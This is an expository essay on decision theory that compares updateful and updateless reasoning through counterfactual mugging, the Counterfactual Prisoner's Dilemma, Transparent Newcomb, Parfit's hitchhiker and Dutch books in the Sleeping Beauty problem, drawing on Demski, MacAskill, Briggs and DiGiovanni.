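A more general argument for paying appeals to stability. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter notes that an agent should accept an offer to modify herself today into someone who will pay in a mugging tomorrow. Ordinary expected utility alone justifies this, so an agent who can modify herself would not remain updateful about future tosses. The argument is strong for future muggings, but it does not apply to an agent who learns of the game and the result at the same time. Given her current probabilities, modifying herself to pay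 this time costs $100 and gains her nothing.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that recommendations to pay belong to a theory of commitment and are mistakenly treated as rivals to CDT and EDT. On this reading, an agent can consistently hold that she should commit to paying if she gets the chance, and that she should refuse to pay if she never committed.

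Some changes to the problem give even an updateful agent a reason to pay. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if Omega plays repeatedly, paying now improves the agent's chance of receiving $10,000 in the next round. If the next round uses a fresh coin, that improvement is easily worth $100.

Omega might also predict the agent's choice by simulating her and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. The agent then can't be sure that the coin really landed tails. If she thinks there is a one-half probability that she is the simulation, and she cares how much money the real agent gets, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 to her. Similar reasoning led the CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Nesov's version rules out both reasons for paying, since the meeting happens only once and the agent knows how the coin landed.

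### Where the prior comes from

Without those reasons, the case for paying rests on the ex ante calculation, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where its two probabilities of one half come from. Nesov's agent learns about the game and its result at the same time, so she never knew of this toss without knowing how it came out. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, notes that people who analyse the mugging have to extrapolate a suitable prior from a description in which the coin has already landed.

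Paying is better ex ante only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, so the choice of prior can change whether an updateless agent pays. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Omega asks for $10 in the real world in exchange for $1 million in a world the agent always thought incredibly unlikely. Even an updateless agent refuses if her prior probability for that world was below about 1 in 100,000.

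The prior is even harder to specify when Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. In one version on LessWrong, the outcome depends on whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd or even. The agent could calculate this, so its prior has to specify how much arithmetic it already knows. *Two Types of Updatelessness* raises the same difficulty with the question of whether a large number is prime. An agent that applies every test before choosing a policy will know the answer and may refuse to pay, but one that applies too few may know too little to choose a sensible policy. There is no obvious point between these extremes at which the agent should stop testing.

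A reader of Nesov's post invented a predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent is about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega, which then tosses its coin. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent.

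One answer, that No-mega no longer matters once Omega has appeared, relies on updating. An updateless agent who ignores the heads branch for the same reason would refuse to pay. Another reader suggests that No-mega has an equally likely opposite that rewards payers, so the two cancel out. This works only if the agent's prior gives them equal probability.

### Lizard World and the weekly mugging

Demski develops this worry with an example he calls Lizard World. An agent's prior assigns a 50 percent probability to living on Earth and 50 percent to living among lizards who value updateful behaviour for its own sake. The lizards reward her greatly if her policy matches an updateful agent's, which includes refusing to pay muggers on Earth. She then finds herself on Earth, and Omega asks her for $100.

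Suppose the lizards' reward is worth $10,000. Under her prior, a policy of paying on Earth is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so she refuses. Decades on Earth without seeing a lizard don't change the calculation, because she never updates her prior. Even a tiny prior probability for the lizards can determine her choice if the reward is large enough. At one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would be enough.

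The lizards could equally reward some other behaviour on Earth, and an updateless agent would have to weigh that reward too. The problem is serious because an agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior. Demski mentions the Solomonoff distribution, which gives many strange worlds non-negligible probability. Those who say that UDT solves the mugging usually assume that the agent's prior matches the problem description and contains nothing else important. A realistic agent would have to learn that it faces such a problem, and UDT does not guarantee in general that the agent will act on what it learns.

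In Demski's other case, which involves no exotic worlds, Omega returns every week, asks the agent for another $100, and says it is still using the original toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week it predicted she would pay on tails. Each payment has the same ex ante value as the first, so an updateless agent with linear utility pays forever. Over a year the policy is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 by her prior, but she has handed over $5,200 and received nothing.

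A payer would soon see the benefit in her bank balance if Omega flipped a fresh coin each week, but she will never see it if Omega keeps using a single coin that landed tails. Readers who would pay once may feel foolish by the hundredth week, and Demski suspects that the unease grows if Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin. The weekly payer has not been irrational by her own prior, but her losses are real and arise without any side-bet.

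### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski's response builds on *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which considers agents who have failed to conceive of some possibility. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of such a possibility, she works out what prior she should have had at the start, and from then on follows whichever policy still open to her is best by that prior. This differs from conditionalization, because the old prior gave the new possibility no probability to update.

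In counterfactual mugging, an agent who first hears about Omega becomes aware of a new kind of game. She can ask what probability she should have given to heads in such a game, answer one half, and pay. Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't expand her awareness, so it gives her no reason to revise the prior again.

This kind of open-mindedness has a drawback, which Macé and colleagues illustrate with the game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor drive towards each other, and each can swerve or "dare" by driving on. The predictor moves first. If it foresees that Alice would dare even after seeing it dare, it swerves. But Alice does not think of "crazy" predictors, which dare whatever she does, until she sees the predictor dare. With the payoffs in the example, always daring is worth −10 times the probability she should have given to the predictor being crazy, and swerving when the predictor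 dares is worth −1. So she swerves if that probability is above 1/10.

A normal predictor that foresees this can dare to make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can be both always optimal by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation. They choose optimality, so their version of updatelessness has a weakness that critics usually attribute to updateful agents.

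Demski extends open-mindedness from new possibilities to doubts about the prior itself. He argues that people do not know exactly what their priors are or which priors they would endorse on reflection, so they should be able to learn about this as they go. He considers, without fully endorsing, a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At time t, the agent follows the updateless policy for a prior that already includes the evidence up to some point f(t), and f(t) increases without limit. The agent can lag behind its evidence for a long time, but it must eventually update on every fact. It would therefore at some point stop obeying the lizards and stop paying for the old coin toss.

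If such an agent updated on the coin after 100 weekly payments, it would lose $10,000 on tails and gain $1 million on heads. Under the original prior, its policy would still have an expected value of $495,000, although paying for longer would be worth more.

Demski also sketches a reason for paying only some of the time. He treats the two branches as parties to a negotiation and uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose the agent starts with $500, Omega will ask five times, and each branch would have $0 without a deal. Two payments leave $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads, for a product of 6.15 million. Three payments give $200 × $30,500 = 6.1 million, and five give zero. The product is highest at two payments, so the agent pays twice. Demski calls this hand-waving and admits that in a single mugging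 the tails branch has no reason to bargain, because it only loses.

His later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), runs into the same difficulty. It divides the prior into hypotheses, takes the updateful policy as the fallback, and maximizes the product of the gains over that fallback. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying yields $100 less than the fallback under one of them, so the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both outcomes of the fair coin, only the expected gain of $4,950 matters, so the agent pays. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the prior is divided.

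Demski anticipates the objection that any agent who updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. He replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) has since sketched basic results of this type for several versions of UDT, which weakens that reply. He also argued that an agent should preserve its policy only if it trusts the prior behind it, and that an agent with a very broad prior may have good reason not to trust it.

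A bookie can also exploit an agent that eventually updates by selling it a commitment and later a release from it. If the agent will stop paying Omega after week 100, then before the toss it values a commitment to pay in week 101 at $4,950, ignoring any discount for delay. The bookie can sell it that commitment for $4,000 and, if the coin lands tails, sell it the release for $50 in week 101. As before, the agent avoids the loss if it foresees the second offer.

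## Losses that need no side-bet

An agent who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging never ends with less money than she started with, and if the coin lands tails, she ends with more than an agent who pays. A critic has to add hedges or a resold commitment to make her do worse whether the coin lands heads or tails. Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently found a variant that needs neither.

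In the *Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks her for $100 whichever side came up. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
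| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails, she gets $9,900 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. Otherwise she loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. Refusing is $100 better in both cases, and the same holds if the coin lands tails. An agent who reasons this way refuses on both sides and ends with $0. Her loss resembles that of two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other but end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

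### A mugging in each direction

Let x_H be 1 if the agent pays on heads and 0 if she refuses, and let x_T do the same for tails. Her payoffs are

u(heads) = 10,000·x_T − 100·x_H

u(tails) = 10,000·x_H − 100·x_T

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an agent who would pay $100 on tails receives $10,000 on heads. To get the same total either way, she has to bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. The new game adds a second mugging with the coin reversed, so she also pays $100 on heads and receives $10,000 on tails. Each mugging has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin is tossed, and an agent who always pays gets $9,900 whichever way it lands, without a side-bet.

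A ban on side-bets therefore doesn't prevent the loss. The agent also can't protect herself by refusing offers she distrusts, because she loses the $9,900 by refusing Omega's request.

Always paying beats never paying whatever probability the agent gives to heads. The same is true when Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi and asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, no matter how much arithmetic the agent's prior includes. The prior can still affect which policy is best. An updateless agent who gave heads a probability above 100/101, or about 99 percent, would pay on tails only.

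With a fallible predictor, the payer's advantage is no longer certain. If Omega is right 90 percent of the time, always paying averages $8,900 on each side, and never paying averages $1,000 because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer.

### Turning the forgone gain into a sure loss

The refuser in this game forgoes a gain but loses nothing. Leong's later paper *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) changes the payoffs so that refusing leads to a loss. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the game, reveals the result and asks for $1. After she decides, it opens the envelope. If Omega predicted that she would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to her.

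An agent who always refuses loses $1 million in either state, and an agent who always pays loses $1. An agent who pays in only one state loses $1,000,001 in that state and nothing in the other, so no policy avoids a loss in both. Since even the best policy has a sure loss, the evidence against refusing is the $999,999 difference between always refusing and always paying. Replacing prizes with damage mostly changes which outcome counts as zero.

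One reader compared Omega's request to extortion, which an agent might resist to discourage future threats. Leong answers by stipulating that nobody will ever know and that Omega will never do this again. If the coin lands heads, Omega harms the actual agent because of what she would have done on tails. This answers another reader, who would refuse because the other side of the coin never came up, so nobody exists there for Omega to punish.

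### Correlated choices

Leong thought the original case undermined the principle that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what she knows. A critic replied that the agent can respect this principle and still pay, because Omega's prediction about tails is a fact about the heads world, and her choice on heads is evidence about what Omega predicted.

An updateful EDT agent can use this evidence. Suppose she gives probability c to making the same choice on the other side of the coin, whichever act she considers. Paying is worth 10,000c − 100 dollars to her and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − c), so she pays if c is above 50.5 percent. She collects $9,900 even though she has updated on the coin. A CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed and refuses to pay, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

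The case therefore counts only against updateful agents who ignore the connection between their choices on the two sides or think there is none. Cousin_it pointed out that the agent observes something different on each side, so her choices need not match. Leong suggested weakening the connection further by having Omega ask for $200 on tails. Always paying then yields $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, but an agent who pays $100 might not pay $200. Even so, an EDT agent on tails pays if c is above 51 percent, a low threshold for someone who uses the same reasoning on both sides.

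If an EDT agent on heads is already certain what she would have done on tails, her choice gives her no evidence about the prediction, so she keeps the $100. For her choice to be evidence, she needs to know that her choices on heads and tails will match without yet knowing what they will be.

Leong accepted that someone who pays in this game need not pay in counterfactual mugging. In this game the agent can expect $10,000 in the world she is in, while in the mugging the prize exists only in a world she knows is not actual.

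### The full box and the ride to town

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see what is in both boxes, so an EDT agent's choice no longer gives it helpful evidence about their contents. The small box always holds $1,000, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only the large box after seeing it full.

If an updateful agent saw that both boxes were full, she would take both, because that would get her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Omega foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so she gets $1,000. An updateless agent would take only the large box, so Omega fills it and she gets $1,000,000. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, and both agents take the $1,000 when the large box is empty, the updateful agent averages $11,000 and the updateless agent averages $990,010.

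EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Once the agent can see the money, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, writes on his blog that he was surprised when many of his students who favoured one box in the ordinary problem agreed that their reasoning also supported one box here. They argued that committing to one box makes the million likely to be there, which is not the reasoning behind EDT.

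Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure with higher stakes. A traveller with no money on her is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly will take her to town only if he foresees that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival, which he cannot force her to do. Once in town, an updateful traveller would already be safe and would gain nothing by paying, so she would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. An updateless traveller would pay, so the driver takes her to town and she survives.

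Neither case contains a side-bet or a coin flip. With a perfect predictor, the agent's policy determines the outcome, so there is no risk to hedge. These cases count against updating more directly than the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma does, because an updateful agent fails in them whether she follows EDT or CDT.

As in the mugging, she would succeed if she could commit before the prediction, so the dispute is about an agent who has not committed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the advice to leave the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb "insane".

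### Winnings compared with Dutch books

An agent who falls for a Dutch book does badly by her own valuations, because she could have declined the trades that left her worse off. The two-boxer in Transparent Newcomb, by contrast, ends up with $1,000 more than she started with and makes the best choice available given the boxes in front of her. Philosophers criticize her with the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which is that an agent with a different disposition gets more.

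A two-boxer can answer that the agents never had the same options. Only one of them faced a box containing $1,000,000, and the two-boxer would have left with even more in that position. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' situations are more alike because both see the same coin and receive the same request, but the predictions about them still differ.

Critics also object that winnings depend on what the environment happens to reward. Their target is usually functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed and which is closely related to updateless decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes a similar point with a world that burns FDT's followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and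 Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma. MacAskill replies that they can't define this class precisely or say why it matters.

The persecution examples differ from the cases above because in those cases Omega and the driver respond to what the agent would do, whatever theory leads her to do it. For example, a traveller who would pay out of politeness also gets a ride.

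In problems of that kind, the updateless agent is never certain to do worse than the updateful one. If one policy has a higher payoff than another in every state, it has a higher ex ante value under any prior, so an updateless agent who knows the payoffs never chooses the worse one. If Omega rewarded refusal instead, the updateless agent would refuse. Updateful agents have no such guarantee, as the hitchhiker problem illustrates.

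### Demski's test for decision procedures

Abram Demski has tried to say more exactly when a comparison of winnings is fair. He uses the term *decision-point* for what philosophers usually call a decision problem, which is an agent's beliefs and preferences together with the acts open to her. A *decision procedure* assigns an act to each decision-point. A *decision problem*, in his sense, is a function from a decision procedure to an outcome, possibly with some chance involved.

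Transparent Newcomb is then a function with the following steps:

1. Omega checks what the procedure would do on seeing a full box.
2. It fills the large box or leaves it empty.
3. The procedure chooses on the basis of what the agent actually sees.
4. The agent receives the payoff.

The problem may depend on what the procedure does at several decision-points, but not on its internal reasoning. This rules out problems that include a law against believing a theory. Demski judges a procedure by its expected utility over a broad range of permitted problems.

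The comparison also requires accurate beliefs. In the *Smoking Lesion*, a gene causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, but smoking is harmless. CDT recommends smoking. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer indicates the gene. An agent who knows this can't believe the statistics apply to her. Demski thinks it unfair to judge a procedure by how it acts on probabilities that its own behaviour makes false.

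He considers two ways to state the requirement. Under *observation calibration*, an agent who observes o must assign each world w the probability P(w | o), where P gives the true frequencies of worlds when an agent with her procedure faces the problem. The condition doesn't apply to observations with probability zero. A predictor may also consider what the agent would do after an observation she never makes in the actual world.

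Under *subjective-state calibration*, an agent's beliefs in a given state must match the frequencies of worlds across all the occasions on which her decision procedure is consulted in that state, including those a predictor only imagines. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the real agent to pay if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, Omega imagines asking her after tails. If she were certain of tails on all these occasions, she would be wrong half the time, so she must give probability one half to being part of Omega's reasoning after heads. Even an updateful agent then pays, as in the version of the mugging where she may be a simulation.

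Subjective-state calibration favours updateful agents because it allows only problems in which their current beliefs include what they need to choose well. Observation calibration favours updateless agents because it also allows problems in which a predictor acts on a hypothetical observation while the agent treats her own observation as settled. If she is judged by her average performance in those problems, she should pay in the mugging and take one box in Transparent Newcomb.

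Demski leans towards observation calibration. He argues that nearly every problem that meets subjective-state calibration can be restated to meet observation calibration, while restating problems in the other direction seems to restrict what predictors can do. He also dislikes that subjective-state calibration requires a rule for counting observers. But he allows that the two conditions may be equally general, which would remove much of the advantage he sees for updateless choice.

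Demski concedes that updatelessness has a drawback. CDT and EDT need only the information in the decision-point, which for CDT must include causal information. An updateless procedure also needs a prior, and the problem doesn't supply one. Suppose two agents are about to open a box that may contain No-mega, the predictor that pays $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. One gives No-mega a probability of 10 percent, the other 50 percent. Both then meet Omega and learn that the coin landed tails. Their beliefs about the world may now be identical, but by their priors the first should pay and the second should refuse. No rule that uses only their current beliefs can give the updateless answer for both agents. Demski suggests storing the prior alongside those beliefs, which leads back to open-minded updatelessness.

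### Whether acts and policies answer different questions

Some philosophers think the two sides don't really disagree. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. He argues that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, because it recommends a procedure for an agent to have, while they directly assess acts.

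MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, assesses both acts and dispositions by their expected effects. Under this theory, the hitchhiker's best disposition can be to pay even though her best act, once she is in town, is to keep the money. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a real agent would depend on the world she lives in and on her limited time to calculate, so it would not resemble any of the standard theories.

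Demski reports a similar view from conversations with Daniel Herrmann, who holds that updateful theories are about which act is best and updateless theories are about which policy is best. Wyeth also separates these questions in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, and adds a third, which agent is best to build. He presents the three theories as levels of simplification. Action theory separates the decision-maker from the rest of the world, and *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* says that policy theory applies when the environment may read the agent's policy directly. Wyeth would take one box in Newcomb's problem because he might be in the predictor's simulation. If he knew he wasn't, he would take both, but he would still design an agent to take one box if there were many such predictors.

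MacAskill's example *Bomb* shows why someone might want to separate the questions. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a note saying that Left contains the bomb. Under FDT, the agent should still take Left and burn to death.

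Judged by the prior, that policy loses nothing except in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs and the agent burns to death. It is better than always paying $100 unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill considers the advice absurd because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who knows the outcome of each act should choose the best one. The same principle requires the agent to take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb and to keep the money in town, so anyone who accepts it must accept lower winnings in those two cases.

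In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Demski replied that a decision problem must specify how agents get into the situation it describes. Bomb specifies how often the predictor errs, so he judges the policy over all the cases the description allows. In most of them, a person who takes Left finds no bomb.

Demski argues that if procedures are judged by their average performance, it no longer matters whether one asks about acts or policies. But whether to judge them that way is part of the dispute. MacAskill can agree that an agent who takes Left does better on average and still deny that this makes it right to take Left when the bomb is there.

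Demski's other argument is that observers recognize an animal as an agent because its parts and actions serve common purposes, so good advice to an agent should not set her decisions against one another. This requirement conflicts with time-slice rationality, the view that what an agent should do at a given moment depends only on her state at that moment.

Demski considers, without settling on it, one precise version of the principle, which forbids a set of choices if another set would be better from the viewpoint of at least one decision-point and worse from none. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out refusing on both sides, because always paying gets the agent $9,900 more on each side. It does not rule out refusing in counterfactual mugging, where an agent who knows that the coin landed tails loses $100 by paying. It also does not require the hitchhiker to pay. In the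 desert, she wants her later self to hand over the $1,000, but once she is in town and regards her rescue as settled, she is better off keeping it.

Demski accepts that an agent may refuse the mugging if she cares only about what happens in the real world. He suggests treating the question of which world is real as part of her uncertainty about what she values. An agent who treats every fact this way would be fully updateful, and one with no uncertainty about her values would be fully updateless. He says he has not fully worked out this idea.

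## Sleeping Beauty and the book against evidential thirders

Memory loss, like a predictor, can make one choice count more than once. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, and if the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. After each awakening, a drug makes her forget waking. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then assign to heads?

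*Thirders* answer 1/3 and *halfers* answer 1/2. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) sets out the probabilities each side gives to Beauty's three possible awakenings.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The argument for 1/3 comes from Adam Elga. The two tails awakenings belong to the same world and feel the same to Beauty, so she should give them equal probability. The researchers don't need to toss the coin until after the Monday awakening. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, the fair coin would still be untossed, so she should consider heads and tails equally likely. All three awakenings therefore get the same probability.

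David Lewis argued that when Beauty wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, as she did on Sunday. She already knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so in his view waking tells her nothing new about the coin.

Lewis also thought Beauty should conditionalize if she then learns it is Monday, which would raise her probability of heads to 2/3. Draper and Pust published a Dutch book against this step in 2008. In a simple version, a bookie buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents on Sunday. On Monday he tells her what day it is and sells the ticket back for 67 cents, so she loses 17 cents however the coin lands.

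The halfers in Briggs's analysis avoid this book by keeping their credence in heads at one half when they learn the day. They follow SSA with a minimal reference class. Thirders follow SIA, which gives the tails world double weight because Beauty wakes twice in it.

### Hitchcock's book against causal halfers

Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) uses a diachronic Dutch book to argue for 1/3. As Briggs states it, a bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. The bookie adds e, a few cents, so that she prefers accepting to refusing.

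| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 + 2e | +$15 + e |
| Bet at each awakening | +$10 + e | −$10 + e |
| Number of awakenings | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −$5 + 3e | −$5 + 3e |

On Sunday the first bet is worth 1.5e, so Beauty accepts it. Suppose she is a halfer who follows CDT. When she wakes, she treats her choice at any other awakening as fixed. What she wins or loses there is the same whether she accepts or refuses now, so it doesn't affect her decision. The current bet is worth ½(10 + e) + ½(−10 + e) = e. She accepts it every time and loses about $5 in both states.

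A halfer who follows EDT refuses the second bet. She has the same beliefs, desires and way of choosing at every awakening, so she expects to make the same choice each time. Accepting would then cost her about $20 on tails, and her expected value would be ½(10 + e) + ½(−20 + 2e) = −5 + 1.5e, which is negative for small e. According to Briggs, Frank Arntzenius had already noticed in 2002 that a book of this kind works only if Beauty follows CDT.

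### What Beauty has to know about the bets

Critics usually require that the bookie know no more than the agent. Hitchcock meets this condition by putting the bookie through the experiment too. The researchers wake him whenever they wake Beauty, and he can't tell the days apart either, so he has to offer the same bet each time.

Briggs thinks this is the wrong restriction, because a bookie could mislead an agent unknowingly. The proper test is whether the agent would still accept the bets if she knew exactly how he offers them. Suppose you think rain is as likely as not. A bookie sells you a $5 ticket that pays $10 if it rains, but he offers it only when the day will be dry. When it will rain, he sells you a ticket on dry weather instead. You lose every time because you don't know his method, even though your probabilities may be coherent.

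Joseph Halpern proposed a book against thirders in 2005 that fails this test. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails. When she wakes, she takes one that loses her $20 on heads and wins her $10 on tails. If she takes each bet once, she loses $5 either way, apart from small bonuses.

But the result depends on whether the bookie also offers the second bet on Tuesday. If he offers it only on Monday, a fully informed Beauty can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her probability of heads is then one half, so the bet is worth about −$5 to her and she refuses it. If he offers it at every awakening, she wins $20 on tails and finishes about $5 ahead. He can guarantee her a loss only by leading her to expect an offer on Tuesday and then not making it.

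### Briggs's book against evidential thirders

Briggs found a book against thirders that needs no deception. Later writers usually cite a 2010 version of it. The bookie again offers one bet on Sunday and another at every awakening, and Beauty knows this.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15 + 2e | −$15 + e |
| Bet at each awakening | −$20 + e | +$5 + e |
| Number of awakenings | 1 | 2 |
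| Total | −$5 + 3e | −$5 + 3e |

The Sunday bet is worth 1.5e, as before. When Beauty wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she follows EDT, she also expects to accept the bet at both tails awakenings, so she doubles her winnings on tails. The bet is then worth

1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + e) = 5e/3

Since this is positive, she accepts. On heads, she wins about $15 on the Sunday bet and loses about $20 on the second. On tails, she loses about $15 and wins back about $10. Her total is −$5 + 3e in both states.

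Leaving out e, the four pairings of a probability with a theory of choice value the two awakening bets as follows.

| Beauty's view | Briggs's bet (−$20 on heads, +$5 on tails) | Hitchcock's bet (+$10 on heads, −$10 on tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | −$7.50: refuses | $0: accepts |
| Thirder with CDT | −$3.33: refuses | −$3.33: refuses |
| Halfer with EDT | −$5.00: refuses | −$5.00: refuses |
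| Thirder with EDT | $0: accepts | −$10.00: refuses |

The small bonus e makes acceptance slightly better in the two cases worth $0.

As with the traveller on the short or long road, a causal thirder correctly accounts for the repeated bet through her probabilities, and an evidential halfer does so through her payoffs. A causal halfer makes neither adjustment. An evidential thirder makes both, so she gives the payoff on tails four times the weight of the payoff on heads, when she should give it only twice the weight. As a result, she will risk $20 to win $5.

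Briggs proves that the causal thirder and the evidential halfer are safe from Dutch books in general. Both accept a bet only if its ex ante value is positive once every repetition is counted, so the bets they accept can't add up to a loss in every state. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at awakenings she can't tell apart, that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin, and that accepting it has no effects beyond the stated payoff.

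*Bayesian Beauty* (2020) also argues that thirders are safe, by representing the problem in a standard Bayesian framework where their answer satisfies the usual principles of rationality. But a thirder who follows EDT doesn't bet at odds that match her probabilities, so she is still vulnerable to Briggs's book even if her beliefs are sound.

Briggs concludes that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. The advice to followers of EDT is open to challenge. Briggs points out that irrelevant details can greatly change what the halfers' rule recommends, and *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) also criticizes the rule. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) presents a variant in which followers of EDT lose whether they are halfers or thirders.

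### Taking the bets away

Suppose the bookie skips the Sunday bet but still offers Briggs's second bet at each awakening. Apart from e, the evidential thirder loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. Her ex ante expected loss is $5, but she no longer has a sure loss. The Sunday bet is an ex ante hedge with a small bonus, so it makes the loss certain without adding to the expected loss.

The expected loss is harder to dismiss. Over 1,000 runs with equal numbers of heads and tails, she would lose $20 in 500 runs and win $10 in the other 500, for a total loss of $5,000. Those runs contain 500 heads awakenings and 1,000 tails awakenings. She calculates that she will break even because she counts $10 at each of the 1,000 tails awakenings, when $10 is her combined winnings from both awakenings in a tails run.

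If the bookie also withdraws the awakening bets, Beauty loses nothing, because the base problem concerns only what she should believe and has no payoffs. In Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, an updateful agent does badly even when there is no bookie, whereas the evidential thirder loses only through side-bets.

### A commitment on Sunday

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2024) agrees that an evidential thirder will take both bets but denies that this makes her irrational. DiGiovanni points out that a theory of choice ranks only the acts available to an agent when she decides, and that a commitment can change which acts are available later.

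Suppose Beauty can commit on Sunday to which bets she will take. She has learned nothing yet, so she gives heads a probability of one half. Taking both bets would cost her about $5 for certain, and taking only the second would cost her about $5 on average. Taking only the Sunday bet is worth 1.5e. She commits to taking only the Sunday bet and avoids the loss without giving up SIA or EDT.

Suppose she can't commit. She takes the Sunday bet, then wakes to find the bookie offering the second one. The second bet is favourable by her current probabilities, whether or not she took the first. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it just because an earlier self with different probabilities would have wanted her to. He compares her to an agent who first hears of counterfactual mugging after the toss and so need not pay.

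The comparison is imperfect because an agent in the mugging has learned how the coin landed, so she can say that the other outcome is no longer possible, while both outcomes are still possible when Beauty wakes. Beauty was also certain on Sunday that she would have the experience of waking. Her defence therefore depends on SIA being right to treat waking as evidence for tails. DiGiovanni replies that an objection to SIA would need an argument separate from the Dutch book.

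### Beliefs that Beauty doesn't act on

DiGiovanni considers the objection that someone who commits to act as if she had never updated doesn't use her updated beliefs, so it is unclear in what sense she holds them. It also seems inconsistent for Beauty to rely on SIA when she hasn't committed but not when she has. He answers that she uses her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make. If a commitment has settled what she will do, EDT doesn't require her to compare that action with options she no longer has.

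Another objection treats ex ante optimality as a basic requirement of rationality, so that choices should always be best by some prior. DiGiovanni says he can't prove such a critic wrong, although he finds it more natural to act on one's current beliefs. But he thinks the Dutch book was supposed to give even people who don't already accept updateless choice a reason to reject updateful choice. If the Dutch book needs ex ante optimality as a premise, it can't also be an independent argument for ex ante optimality.

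He also rejects Briggs's inference from a theory of choice to a belief about the coin. If that inference were sound, someone unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would have to adjust her probability of heads to match her confidence in each theory, although neither theory is about coins.

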